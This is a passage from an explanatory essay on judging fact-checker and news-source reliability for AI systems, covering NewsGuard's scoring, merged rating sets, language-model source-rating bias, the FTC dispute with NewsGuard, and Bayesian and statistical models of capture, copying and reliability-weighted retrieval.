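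### How a state-run fact-checker would score

The table shows two possible scores for a hypothetical government fact-checking unit that names its owner, editor and writers, labels its content properly and publishes a few corrections every year. One is its score if it investigates carefully, and the other is its score if it repeatedly calls true reports false because a ministry has denied them.

| Criterion | Careful unit | Unit that repeats false denials |
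|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 0 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 5 |
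| Names its content creators | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** |

So a unit could fail both of the criteria that deal most directly with truth and still score 60, which NewsGuard calls "Credible with Exceptions". In practice it would probably score less, because labelling a true story "fake" puts a falsehood in the headline, and a unit that did so regularly would lose another 10 points. If it also deleted its mistakes quietly, as PIB did with the Intelligence Bureau job notice, it could lose the 12.5 points for corrections, leaving it with 37.5.

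Under NewsGuard's rules, a government-owned site that accurately but uncritically quotes its owner's false claims can fail the 22-point criterion, especially if no effective charter protects its independence. NewsGuard does mark state media down. It gave RT, the Russian state broadcaster, 20 points and its harshest warning. But the rule applies only "in some cases", and an analyst has to decide how many false denials are too many. In the made-up version of PIB that is right about 90 bogus welfare schemes and wrong about eight embarrassing reports, one analyst could reasonably see a generally accurate site with a few bad errors, and another a site that misleads people on the most important topics. Their scores could differ by 40 points, and a user couldn't learn from either score which verdicts to doubt.

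None of NewsGuard's nine criteria directly measures whether an owner interferes. A site earns the 7.5 points for ownership by telling readers who owns it, which a state-run unit can also do. Hiding a government owner can lose a site many more than those 7.5 points, because NewsGuard also treats undisclosed one-sided coverage as irresponsible reporting. This gives governments a good reason to be open about their fact-checkers, but an AI system that treats a high score as evidence of independence will be giving credit for disclosure.

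### What other raters measure

Media Bias/Fact Check, the American site where Van Zandt rated the GFCN "Questionable", scores political lean and factual accuracy separately. It bases its accuracy rating partly on how often other fact-checkers have found an outlet's claims false. This makes sense for a newspaper, but it is circular when the outlet is itself a fact-checker, because its rating would then depend partly on its peers' verdicts.

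Ad Fontes Media, another American company, also rates lean and reliability, but it starts from individual articles and programmes. Analysts from the left, the right and the centre score each one, and Ad Fontes averages their marks. Unlike NewsGuard's criteria or certification by peers, this mix of analysts provides some protection against a shared outlook.

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started, certifies that an outlet has suitable procedures, for instance on ownership, corrections and editorial independence, and that it follows them. It does not judge whether articles are true. An outlet describes its own practices, and an outside auditor then checks them. The result is closer to an IFCN certificate than to a NewsGuard score.

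### Six sets of ratings in one score

Raters mostly rank sites alike, despite their different methods. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that they generally correlated highly. The six were NewsGuard, Ad Fontes, Media Bias/Fact Check, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, and two lists compiled by fact-checkers and researchers. The team then merged the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 sites, and anyone can download the scores.

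No rater had covered all the sites, so the first step was to estimate the missing scores, which statisticians call imputation. If sites that do well with NewsGuard usually do well with Ad Fontes too, a program can estimate the Ad Fontes score of a site that only NewsGuard has rated. The estimate is often good, but it adds no new information about that site, so the site's combined score will mostly reflect NewsGuard's opinion.

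The second step, principal component analysis, finds the single scale that preserves as much of the difference between sites as possible. With two raters, both sets of scores can be put on the same scale and each site plotted as a point, with one rater's score on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If the raters mostly agree, the points form a long, thin cloud. The analysis fits a line along the length of the cloud, and a site's position on that line is its combined score. For two raters whose scores correlate at 0.8, the line captures 90% of the variation, and the other 10% is their disagreement. With six raters, the cloud has six dimensions, but the method is the same.

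This method gives the most weight to raters who agree with the rest, whether or not they are right. If five raters make the same mistake about a site and the sixth avoids it, the combined score will mostly follow the five. The six sets of ratings were also not fully independent. The Iffy index draws on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which makes it close to what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, a source that repeats another's judgments whether or not they are true. Some of Lin's co-authors had also helped to compile the two research lists.

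Science Feedback, a French organisation that checks scientific claims, also merges several raters' judgements of websites into "consensus" credibility scores. A developer who uses either set should find out how many real ratings lie behind each score, and whether any raters copied from another.

### Scores from links

Human raters are slow, so some researchers estimate a site's reliability from the links between websites. They start with sites that people have already rated and assume that sites tend to link to others of similar reliability. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) reports that Williams and colleagues combined links with social media data and classified 81.9% of sites correctly, compared with 78.2% for the older language model GPT-3.5.

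Suppose a program gives every site the average score of the sites that link to it. A group of sites that link to one another can exploit this rule, because one link from a reputable site can raise the whole group to that site's score. For example, sites A, B and C all link to one another, and a reputable site with a score of 0.9 links to A. B's score is the average of A's and C's, and C's is the average of A's and B's, so all three scores must be equal. A's score is the average of B's, C's and 0.9, so all three must be 0.9. The result would be the same for a group of 300 sites.

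Better programs let trust fade with each step, or divide a site's trust among all the sites it links to, so the group would gain less. Fact-checkers still pose a special problem because they often link to false stories to refute them. A program that cannot distinguish a rebuttal from a recommendation might raise the hoax's score and lower the fact-checker's.

### Language models as raters

A developer could also ask a language model which sites are reliable. Yang and Menczer tested this on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Their paper first appeared in 2023, but these results come from the February 2025 version, which covers models from 2024. They gave each model only a web address and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if it did not know the site. They compared these ratings with Lin and colleagues' combined scores, after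 removing sites missing from a list of the 5.5 million most popular. That left 7,523 sites, so about a third of the rated sites had closed or had very few visitors.

The models' ratings correlated moderately with the experts' (0.50 on average) but strongly with one another (0.79). The larger models more often labeled a site as unfamiliar, while the smaller ones made obvious errors more often. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which has the same initials.

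Given these two correlations, a developer would gain little by polling several models. If the models' errors were independent, an average of all nine would correlate with the experts at about 0.87. Because the models agree so closely with one another, the figure would be only about 0.55. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned from much the same text, and warn that somebody could exploit this by filling the web with fake reviews of news sources.

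To measure political lean, the study compared each model's ratings with the experts' on 2,683 sites whose audiences leaned towards one American party, judging by which registered voters shared them on Twitter. Relative to the experts, all of the nine models except GPT-4 and o1-mini were significantly more generous to left-leaning sites than to right-leaning ones. The experts had themselves given left-leaning sites higher ratings on average. If they were too kind to the left, the models' real lean is larger than the study found, and if they were too harsh on it, the real lean is smaller.

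Telling a model that it was a Republican made it favour right-leaning sites, and telling it that it was a Democrat usually had the opposite effect. The model's ratings came closest to the experts' when it played an independent or when the researchers averaged its ratings across all three roles, but the improvement was modest. An assistant that adopts its user's politics may therefore also adopt that user's view of which sources are reliable.

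The error rates from 2024 probably no longer hold, because today's models are far more capable and assistants can usually read a page before judging it. But the bias may remain, since Yang and Menczer found that larger models in the same family were not consistently more accurate or less biased.

### Why one score per site misleads

All these methods produce one number for a whole site, but reliability depends on the subject. A local paper may cover the town council well and vaccines poorly. A state-run fact-checker's reliability also changes when a claim could embarrass its owner, so a system should ignore the single score in those cases.

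Most sites have no rating. Even NewsGuard, which covers 35,000 publishers, rates only a tiny part of the web, and small fact-checkers that work in less common languages are probably among the most likely to be missing. A system should record unrated sites as unknown. If it treats a missing score as a low one, it will favour organisations that American and European raters have noticed.

A high score may also repeat information the system already has. NewsGuard's criteria on funding, corrections and named editors closely resemble the IFCN's. A fact-checker that publishes its funders and a corrections policy to get the IFCN's certificate will also find it easier to score well with NewsGuard. A system that counts both the certificate and the score in full will credit the fact-checker twice for the same disclosures.

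### The charge of political bias

The conservative Media Research Center has repeatedly accused NewsGuard of favouring the left. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reported that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones, a gap larger than the points for any single criterion. But as with the counts of PolitiFact's verdicts, the gap could result from a biased rater or a real difference between the outlets, and it depends on which outlets the analyst included.

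Some of NewsGuard's scores don't fit the charge of liberal bias well. In June 2024, Fox News and the left-wing magazine Mother Jones both scored 69.5. Yang and Menczer describe a study by Pennycook and Rand in which ordinary people's ratings of news sources followed their politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. This makes it unlikely that expert ratings merely express a liberal outlook, though it doesn't show that NewsGuard's scores are unbiased. A fairer test would be to have analysts from both sides apply the nine criteria to the same articles with the outlets' names removed.

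*A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, points out that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state-run outlet, more than twice as highly as Newsmax, a conservative American channel. It also notes that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax, though the laptop was real. NewsGuard's Matt Skibinski told the Free Beacon that it was cherry-picking, since Fox News and the New York Post both score well above China Daily. He said Newsmax scored lower than China Daily because it had published so much false or misleading content.

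Both sides have a point. Newsmax may well publish more falsehoods than China Daily, since most of China Daily's articles have nothing to do with the Communist Party's crimes. But an assistant that used the scores to choose between them on the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang would favor the accused government's own newspaper. The scores could be fair by NewsGuard's criteria and still be the wrong basis for choosing a source on that subject.

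### The conflict with the Federal Trade Commission

In November 2024 Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. In May 2025, when Ferguson was chairman, the FTC ordered the company to hand over documents going back to 2018. NewsGuard (2026) complained that the order even covered reporters' notes and subscriber lists. The company produced more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, accusing the FTC of punishing it for its opinions.

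The FTC was investigating whether advertising agencies had illegally agreed to keep advertisements off sites accused of misinformation. According to Ferguson's order, NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with FTC demands still outstanding, and FTC staff had narrowed NewsGuard's in January. Three large agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, settled in April. The FTC alleged that the agencies had set a common standard, and that firms like NewsGuard had used the "misinformation" label to cut off money from disfavoured political views. NewsGuard replied that it did not work with those agencies, according to MediaPost's *FTC: Dentsu, Publicis, WPP To Discontinue 'Brand Safety' Standards*. Havas later accepted a similar order, and the FTC noted that the six biggest agencies were now all under such orders.

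When the FTC let Omnicom buy its rival IPG in September 2025, it imposed a condition that effectively stops Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Of the FTC's orders, this one probably hurts NewsGuard most. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) attributes the FTC's campaign to Newsmax's anger about its score, though Techdirt openly sides with NewsGuard.

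The FTC dropped its demand for documents in April 2026, saying the settlement had made it unnecessary. Soon afterwards, a federal judge declined to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm at a hearing on 6 October. News outlets had not reported a ruling by early December.

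The courts will not decide whether the ratings are fair. NewsGuard told MediaPost that the FTC violated the Constitution even if the ratings are biased (*FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*). Developers therefore should not treat a win for either side as a ruling on the scores.

The conflict matters for NewsGuard's independence because a government that can cut off a rater's customers can influence its ratings without owning it. NewsGuard said that its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. This pressure gives it a reason to rate outlets the administration likes more leniently, though according to Ferguson's order, NewsGuard did not claim to have changed what it publishes. Government funding could also give a rater a reason to favor the government. Ferguson cited congressional investigations that found the US State Department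 had funded NewsGuard, which also rates that department's foreign adversaries. A developer can check for both kinds of influence by seeing whether scores changed after the pressure or the payments began, and whether the written assessments justify the changes.

The FTC's worry about a common standard also applies to AI. If every assistant licensed the same ratings, one analyst's mistake could lead all of them to drop an outlet. If assistants used several raters, an outlet that one rater had treated unfairly could still reach readers through another.

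### NewsGuard's own chatbot

NewsGuard first offered its ratings to AI companies in February 2023, as data for training chatbots. *How Can You Trust the News?* (Battelle, 2026) describes NewsGuard AI, a chatbot the company launched in June 2026, which draws on about 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard considers reliable. The service reached Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Austria in September and shares revenue with the publishers it cites, according to *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A good score can now be worth money to a publisher, which makes NewsGuard's borderline decisions more important. Restricting the chatbot to approved sources should keep out a lot of unreliable material, but it could also keep out a small channel like Bharat Samachar, even on the rare occasion when it has a photograph of the document that settles the matter.

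NewsGuard also tests other companies' chatbots. Its reports include a quarterly audit of how often 11 leading AI tools repeat false claims, and a finding that chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The menu above its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* advertises products called "NewsGuard for AI" and "FAILSafe for AI". NewsGuard therefore benefits commercially when the chatbots do badly, because it measures the problem, sells a remedy for it and competes with the firms it tests.

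This doesn't make the results wrong. A wish to embarrass chatbots would explain why they fail often in general, but not why they fail more often in Mandarin. The choice of test questions is a more serious concern, because a test of only false claims would reward a chatbot for denying everything. An outside team could repeat the audit with some true claims that sound false added, and count how many of those the chatbots reject.

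## How to turn doubts about independence into weights

A site-wide score cannot tell an AI system how far to believe a particular verdict, but a likelihood ratio can. Bayes' rule combines the ratio with what the system believed beforehand. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The fact-checker imagined earlier calls 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones "false", so the ratio is 9. Its verdict of "false" therefore moves even odds (1 to 1) to 9 to 1, a 90% chance that the claim is false. If only a fifth of similar reports turn out to be false, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 9 to 4, a 69% chance.

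*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) describes how the makers of a pregnancy test can measure its ratio by trying it on many women and waiting to see who was pregnant. Few fact-checkers have been tested this way, so a developer has to start from rough estimates.

### Adding the risk of capture

Suppose a fact-checker is right 90% of the time when it isn't captured, but there is a 30% chance that it is captured on this topic, meaning that somebody with power over it decides the verdict regardless of the facts. Suppose also that a captured fact-checker always says "false". A false claim then gets a "false" verdict with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93, and a true claim gets one with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37. A "false" verdict is therefore 0.93 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.5, times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, down from 9 times with no chance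 of capture. Starting from even odds, the system should be about 72% sure that the claim is false.

| Chance of capture on the topic | Likelihood ratio of "false" | Belief that the claim is false, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 90% |
| 2% | 7.6 | 88% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The first 10 percentage points of doubt weaken a verdict the most. Honest mistakes already give 10% of true claims a "false" verdict, and a 10% risk of capture raises that to 19%. Careful work cannot make up for this, because even a fact-checker that made no honest mistakes would have a ratio of only 1 divided by the risk of capture, which is 20 for a 5% risk and 3.3 for a 30% risk.

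The risk depends on the topic. A developer might put it at 2% when PIB examines a bogus welfare scheme, and at 60% when it examines a report that embarrasses a minister. The same verdict from PIB would then have a ratio of 7.6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. For a fact-checker that depends on Meta's money, the risk would be highest on claims about Meta.

A shared political outlook needs a milder model, because it is more likely to affect close calls than to dictate every verdict. If a newsroom wrongly rated 20% of one party's true claims "false", instead of the usual 10%, the likelihood ratio for a "false" verdict on that party's claims would fall from 9 to 4.5. That is a serious bias, but the verdict would still raise the probability that a claim is false from 50% to 82%.

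*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a similar model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a source either is perfectly reliable or answers at random. The model includes a setting for how often the random source says yes. A captured fact-checker is like a random source with that setting at one extreme, so that it always says yes or always says no.

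### What a verdict reveals about the fact-checker

Each verdict should also change the system's estimate of the probability that the fact-checker is captured. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, an honest fact-checker would rate it "false" half the time, while a captured one always would. One "false" verdict therefore raises the probability of capture from 30% to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%.

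If the fact-checker then says "false" about a second, unrelated claim, the system should be only 65% sure that this claim is false. It should also lower its belief about the first claim from 72% to 65%, because it has the same evidence about both. A system that doesn't revise its earlier belief will trust the first verdict more only because it came first. Merdes and colleagues found that models which update one report at a time produce order effects of this kind, and they doubt that these effects can be rational.

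A long run of "false" verdicts is stronger evidence of capture when more of the claims examined are true. If half the claims are true, ten "false" verdicts in a row raise the probability that the fact-checker is captured from 30% to more than 99%. If 92% of the claims are false, the same run raises it only to 72%. An AI system therefore needs a rough estimate of the share of false claims before it treats frequent "false" verdicts as evidence of capture.

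An AI system learns more about a fact-checker once it knows whether the claim was true. If the fact-checker said "false" and the claim proves true, the chance of capture rises from 30% to 81%. If the claim proves false, the chance rises only to 32%, because captured and honest fact-checkers would both have called it false. PIB could correctly debunk many bogus welfare schemes without showing how it treats reports that embarrass ministers.

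The jump to 81% assumes that somebody had a motive to deny the claim. Nobody gained when PIB called a genuine Intelligence Bureau job notice fake, so that mistake should raise the system's estimate of PIB's carelessness and leave its estimate of the risk of capture about the same.

### Verdicts against interest

Suppose a state fact-checker rates as false 99% of the false claims that embarrass its government and 90% of the true ones. A "false" rating then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, which raises a 50% probability that the claim is false to only 52%. The fact-checker rates as true 10% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones, so a "true" rating has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a 50% probability that the claim is true to 91%.

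Out of 100 true and 100 false claims, this fact-checker would judge 109 correctly, which is little better than chance. Yet it would say "true" 11 times and be right in 10 of them. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), distinguish a source's reliability on a particular report from its reliability in general. They measure the first as 1 minus the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio, so a useless report scores 0 and a conclusive one scores 1. The state fact-checker's "false" scores 0.09 and its "true" scores 0.9. A system that excluded it as unreliable would lose those 11 useful verdicts.

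The ratio of 10 depends heavily on the fact-checker wrongly confirming only 1% of false claims. At 5%, the ratio would be only 2, and telling 1% from 5% would take many settled cases. It can also be hard to tell what is against a government's interest. A ministry may gladly confirm a scandal about the previous government, or admit a small failure to make its denial of a larger one more believable.

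A fact-checker's silence can also be evidence. If a government unit denies 80% of the false embarrassing reports it sees and 40% of the true ones, and ignores the rest, its silence is three times as likely for a true report (60%) as for a false one (20%). This inference works only for reports that the unit has certainly noticed and would normally answer. A charity with four employees ignores most claims because it has no time, so its silence is little evidence of whether a claim is true.

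Capture should push the likelihood ratio of a fact-checker's verdict towards 1, so that the verdict counts for less. A system should go below 1, treating the verdict as evidence for the opposite, only if it has a record showing that the fact-checker's verdicts are usually wrong. Bovens and Hartmann note that a source known to lie every time is very informative, because a listener can reverse its answers. Real propagandists are less informative because they are sometimes right. The GFCN sometimes cites genuine statistics, and a captured fact-checker that calls everything "false" will be right whenever the claim is false.

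### Fact-checkers with the same owner

Suppose five fact-checkers each have a 30% risk of capture and all say "false". If the five risks are separate, the system can multiply the ratios: 2.5 five times over is about 100, and even odds become 99%. If one owner controls all five, so that they are either all captured or all honest, the calculation is

(0.7 × 0.9⁵ + 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1⁵ + 0.3) = 0.713 ÷ 0.300, or about 2.4

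Five verdicts are then worth slightly less than one, because five honest fact-checkers would all call a false claim "false" only 59% of the time. Unanimity raises the probability of capture from 30% to 59%.

In this model, a four-to-one split is much stronger evidence than unanimity. A captured group never splits, so one "true" verdict shows that all five are honest, and the four "false" verdicts then count in full. The ratio in favor of "false" is 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 ÷ 9, or 729. An owner could exploit this by telling one of the five to dissent, so no system should take the number literally. But some disagreement within a group is reassuring, so an AI system is wrong to reward fact-checkers for never contradicting one another.

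Agreement between rival fact-checkers is stronger evidence than agreement between fact-checkers with the same owner. Suppose a state fact-checker has a 30% risk of always saying "false" about embarrassing reports, and an opposition one has a 30% risk of always saying "true". If both call a report "false", the state's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The opposition's has a ratio of 9, because a captured opposition fact-checker would have said "true". Together they give a ratio of about 23, which raises the probability that the report is false from 50% to 96%. Two state fact-checkers with the same owner would give a combined ratio of only 2.8. X's Community Notes, in which users rate corrections to posts, similarly looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

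If the state fact-checker says "false" and the opposition one says "true", their ratios cancel and the odds stay even. A developer can't settle such a dispute by weighting the labels more carefully, so the system has to look at the evidence, as in the case of the 52 Chinese apps.

Real fact-checkers mostly fall somewhere between fully separate and fully joined. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for AI models used as judges. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

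effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of errors)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6 effective votes.

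Kohli deliberately included ambiguous sentences on which the people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. The figure of 2.2 therefore shouldn't be applied to fact-checkers. The formula could be applied to them if somebody measured how often they make the same mistakes, which the agreement studies did not do.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the answers

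Statisticians have a way to estimate how accurate each rater is even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for errors in patients' medical records. Applied to fact-checkers, it works like this:

1. Guess whether each claim is true or false, for example by taking the majority verdict.
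2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each fact-checker says "false" to false claims and to true ones.
3. Use these rates as likelihood ratios to recalculate the probability that each claim is false.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, counting a claim that is 70% likely to be false as 0.7 of a false claim and 0.3 of a true one. Stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose A, B and C all check the same 100 claims, and the majority says "false" to 60 and "true" to 40. A says "false" to 95% of the claims the majority calls false and 5% of those it calls true. B and C each say "false" to 95% of the first group too, but also to 40% of the second. On three claims, A says "true" while B and C say "false". The odds that each of these claims is false start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A's verdict multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.95, and B's and C's multiply them by 0.95 ÷ 0.40 each. The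 result is 0.45, or a 31% chance that the claim is false. This goes against the majority verdict because B and C say "false" too often.

The Dawid–Skene method works well even with a few bad raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom were adversarial. With five ratings per item, majority vote was right 87.3% of the time and Dawid–Skene was right 94.4% of the time.

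### How a coordinated majority defeats the method

Now suppose three of five fact-checkers follow a ministry's instructions. The ministry picks "true" or "false" for each of 100 claims to suit itself, and it happens to be right half the time. The other two work independently and are each right 90% of the time.

The three followers always form the majority, so the method starts by treating the ministry's answers as the truth. The followers never make a mistake by that standard. The honest fact-checkers agree with the ministry 90% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, so they appear to be right only half the time. The method therefore gives all the weight to the followers and none to the honest pair, and further rounds don't change this.

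The method fails here because it assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states, that raters' errors are independent once the truth is known. For a simple form of the method, *Snorkel* (2017) cites a mathematical guarantee that requires raters to be right more than half the time on average. The five fact-checkers easily meet this condition, averaging 66%, but the guarantee also requires independence.

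The method handles fact-checkers that deny everything more easily than ones that follow a changing line. A fact-checker that rates every claim false does so equally often for true and false claims, so step 2 gives it a ratio of 1. The starting guesses still have to leave some doubt. If they copy a majority that denies everything, every claim begins as certainly false and the method cannot recover.

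Known answers help a developer see which fact-checkers are accurate. If the developer settles 40 of the 100 claims using documents, the followers will turn out to be right about only 20 of those 40, and the honest pair about 36 each. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly used 400 human-assigned labels to set the starting values when it combined labels from two AI models. A developer worried about capture should also keep the known answers fixed in every round, because otherwise the estimates can drift back towards the majority.

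But using known answers to set weights cannot add information that none of the raters has. Kohli tried both the Dawid–Skene method and weighting each AI judge by its accuracy, with access to the correct answers. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Reweighting works in the ministry example only because two of the five fact-checkers are honest. If all five had relied on the same mistaken virologist, no set of weights would have produced the right answer.

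### Detecting copies

A shared mistake, especially an unusual one, is stronger evidence that one fact-checker copied another than a shared correct verdict, which both could have reached independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this idea in a method for finding websites that copy from one another.

Their example has five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source gets all five right. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, with some slips, so a simple vote repeats the copied errors and gets three researchers wrong. The method first puts the chance of copying at 87% for the first two sources, which share three answers, and at 99% for each pair among the other three. It then discounts the suspected copies, votes again and checks which shared answers still look wrong. The first two sources share only correct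 answers, so the chance that one copied the other drops to 18%. The last three share errors, so the method still treats copying among them as likely. It now gets four researchers right, and it gets all five once it also gives accurate sources more weight.

Suppose that independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, that copiers copy 80% of their answers, and that each question has ten possible wrong answers. Under the formula, a shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared wrong answer by about 40, and a disagreement by 0.2. But if each question has only one possible wrong answer, as with a true-or-false verdict, a shared wrong answer multiplies the odds by only 4.2.

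An AI system should therefore look for copying in the text of fact-checks more than in their labels. Two articles that misspell the same official's name or give the same wrong date probably have a common source, while a shared wrong rating of "false" is only weak evidence of one. Publication times will often show which article came first, so the system can discount the copy and keep the original.

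The method reduces a copier's vote without removing it, because a copier may have checked some claims itself. With the same 80% rate, three sources that certainly copy from one another get votes of 1, 0.2 and 0.04, or 1.24 in total. In the ministry example, the three followers agree on all 100 verdicts, which would expose them as copiers. Two honest fact-checkers who agreed with each other would then outvote the three by 2 to 1.24.

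Dong and colleagues stress that a system has to look for copying from the first round. If it votes first, it will already have accepted the copied errors as true, so it won't count sharing them as evidence of copying. An owner who knows the method can also tell its fact-checkers to disagree about trivial matters, since each disagreement cuts the estimated odds of copying by a factor of five. Public records of ownership and staff are harder to manipulate in this way.

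### Reliability weights in retrieval

Researchers have begun to build source reliability into the search step of AI assistants. The simplest approach multiplies a document's relevance by a fixed number for its type of source. A page with a relevance of 0.9 from a source type rated 0.5 would score 0.45, below a page with a relevance of 0.6 from a type rated 0.9, which would score 0.54. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this approach on 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and the share of good documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%.

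The test was small, and the unreliable sources carried labels that identified them. The method also works poorly for contested fact-checkers because it weights the source before anyone has read the verdict. If PIB has a low weight, its pages will rank low even when it confirms a report that embarrasses the government, which is the PIB page an assistant most needs to see. A better search would find pages by relevance and apply the weights after reading them.

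*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates the weights from the sources' answers. The system collects each source's answers to the same questions and counts every source's vote equally at first. It then scores each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers, recounts the votes using the new weights, and repeats. If a question has two possible answers, a source's weight is twice its estimated accuracy, minus one, so a source that seems to be right 90% of the time gets 0.8 and one that seems no better than chance gets zero.

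In the paper's tests, this method beat systems that ignored reliability, including when some sources were right only 10% of the time. The paper notes that majority voting works only if most retrieved documents are trustworthy, but its own method starts with a majority vote. In the ministry example, the method would give each follower a weight of 1 and each honest fact-checker a weight of 0.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates its sources' reliability scores after every question, so it can detect when a source gets worse, for instance after a change of owner. But a source could earn a high score on thousands of easy questions and then use it to mislead people about one important matter. A separate score for claims that the source's owner would like to suppress would reduce this danger.

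### The circularity problem

When people have no outcome to check a source's claims against, they often judge the source by whether it says things they already believe. If a stranger tells you the Earth is flat, you trust them less. Hahn and colleagues call this expectation-based updating, as opposed to the outcome-based updating used by makers of pregnancy tests.

Suppose two AI systems both think there is a 30% chance that a fact-checker is captured, but disagree about a claim. The first is 80% sure that the claim is false and the second is 80% sure that it is true. The fact-checker says "false". By Bayes' rule, the first system should put the chance of capture at 37% and the second at 62%. On the next claim, a "false" verdict will have a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 for the first system and 1.5 for the second. Both calculations are correct, but the systems have drawn different conclusions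 about the fact-checker from the same verdict, without learning whether that verdict was right.

Merdes and colleagues tested two models of this kind in simulations where one source made ten reports about a single claim. The models began with moderate trust in the source and were hardly more accurate than a model whose trust never changed. Neither detected a source that lied consistently, because once a model had started to trust the source, each new lie matched its current estimate of the claim.

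Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of up to 100 agents whose only goal was accuracy. When agents judged sources by their own existing beliefs, some groups split into opposite camps, each almost certain it was right, even when the agents never communicated. Agents with fixed trust split only when they communicated. So judging sources by agreement can polarise a group without dishonesty or political motives, although it isn't the only cause.

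An AI model is especially exposed to this problem because its beliefs come partly from the fact-checkers it is supposed to judge. A model trained on thousands of PolitiFact articles will probably rate PolitiFact as reliable, and a model trained mostly on Russian state media might rate the GFCN as reliable, so neither rating is independent evidence.

A system can still use some of its existing beliefs to judge fact-checkers. If it has read the Eurobarometer, for example, it can reasonably trust the GFCN less for misreporting the survey's figures on Romania, because the survey doesn't depend on any fact-checker. A system should lower a fact-checker's weight for being wrong only if it would still believe the opposite when it ignored all the fact-checkers involved. Otherwise, it should leave the weight alone until better evidence appears. The simulations suggest that it would lose little accuracy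 by waiting.

### Trusted lists, graded weights and abstention

The simplest policy is a trusted list, where the system accepts verdicts only from approved fact-checkers. This is easy to explain and audit. It fails when an approved fact-checker has a conflict of interest, because the system gives 90% confidence to a verdict that deserves 60%. It also ignores useful statements from bodies that are not on the list, such as a tax office's warning about a fake refund message.

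Graded weights avoid these errors but depend on numbers that nobody knows precisely. If the risk of capture could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, a "false" verdict could justify 83% confidence that the claim is false, or only 60%. Reporting just "72%" hides that range. Graded weights also give a fact-checker's owner more to exploit. The owner can build a record of correct verdicts on easy claims, stage a dissent or open several fact-checkers that look separate.

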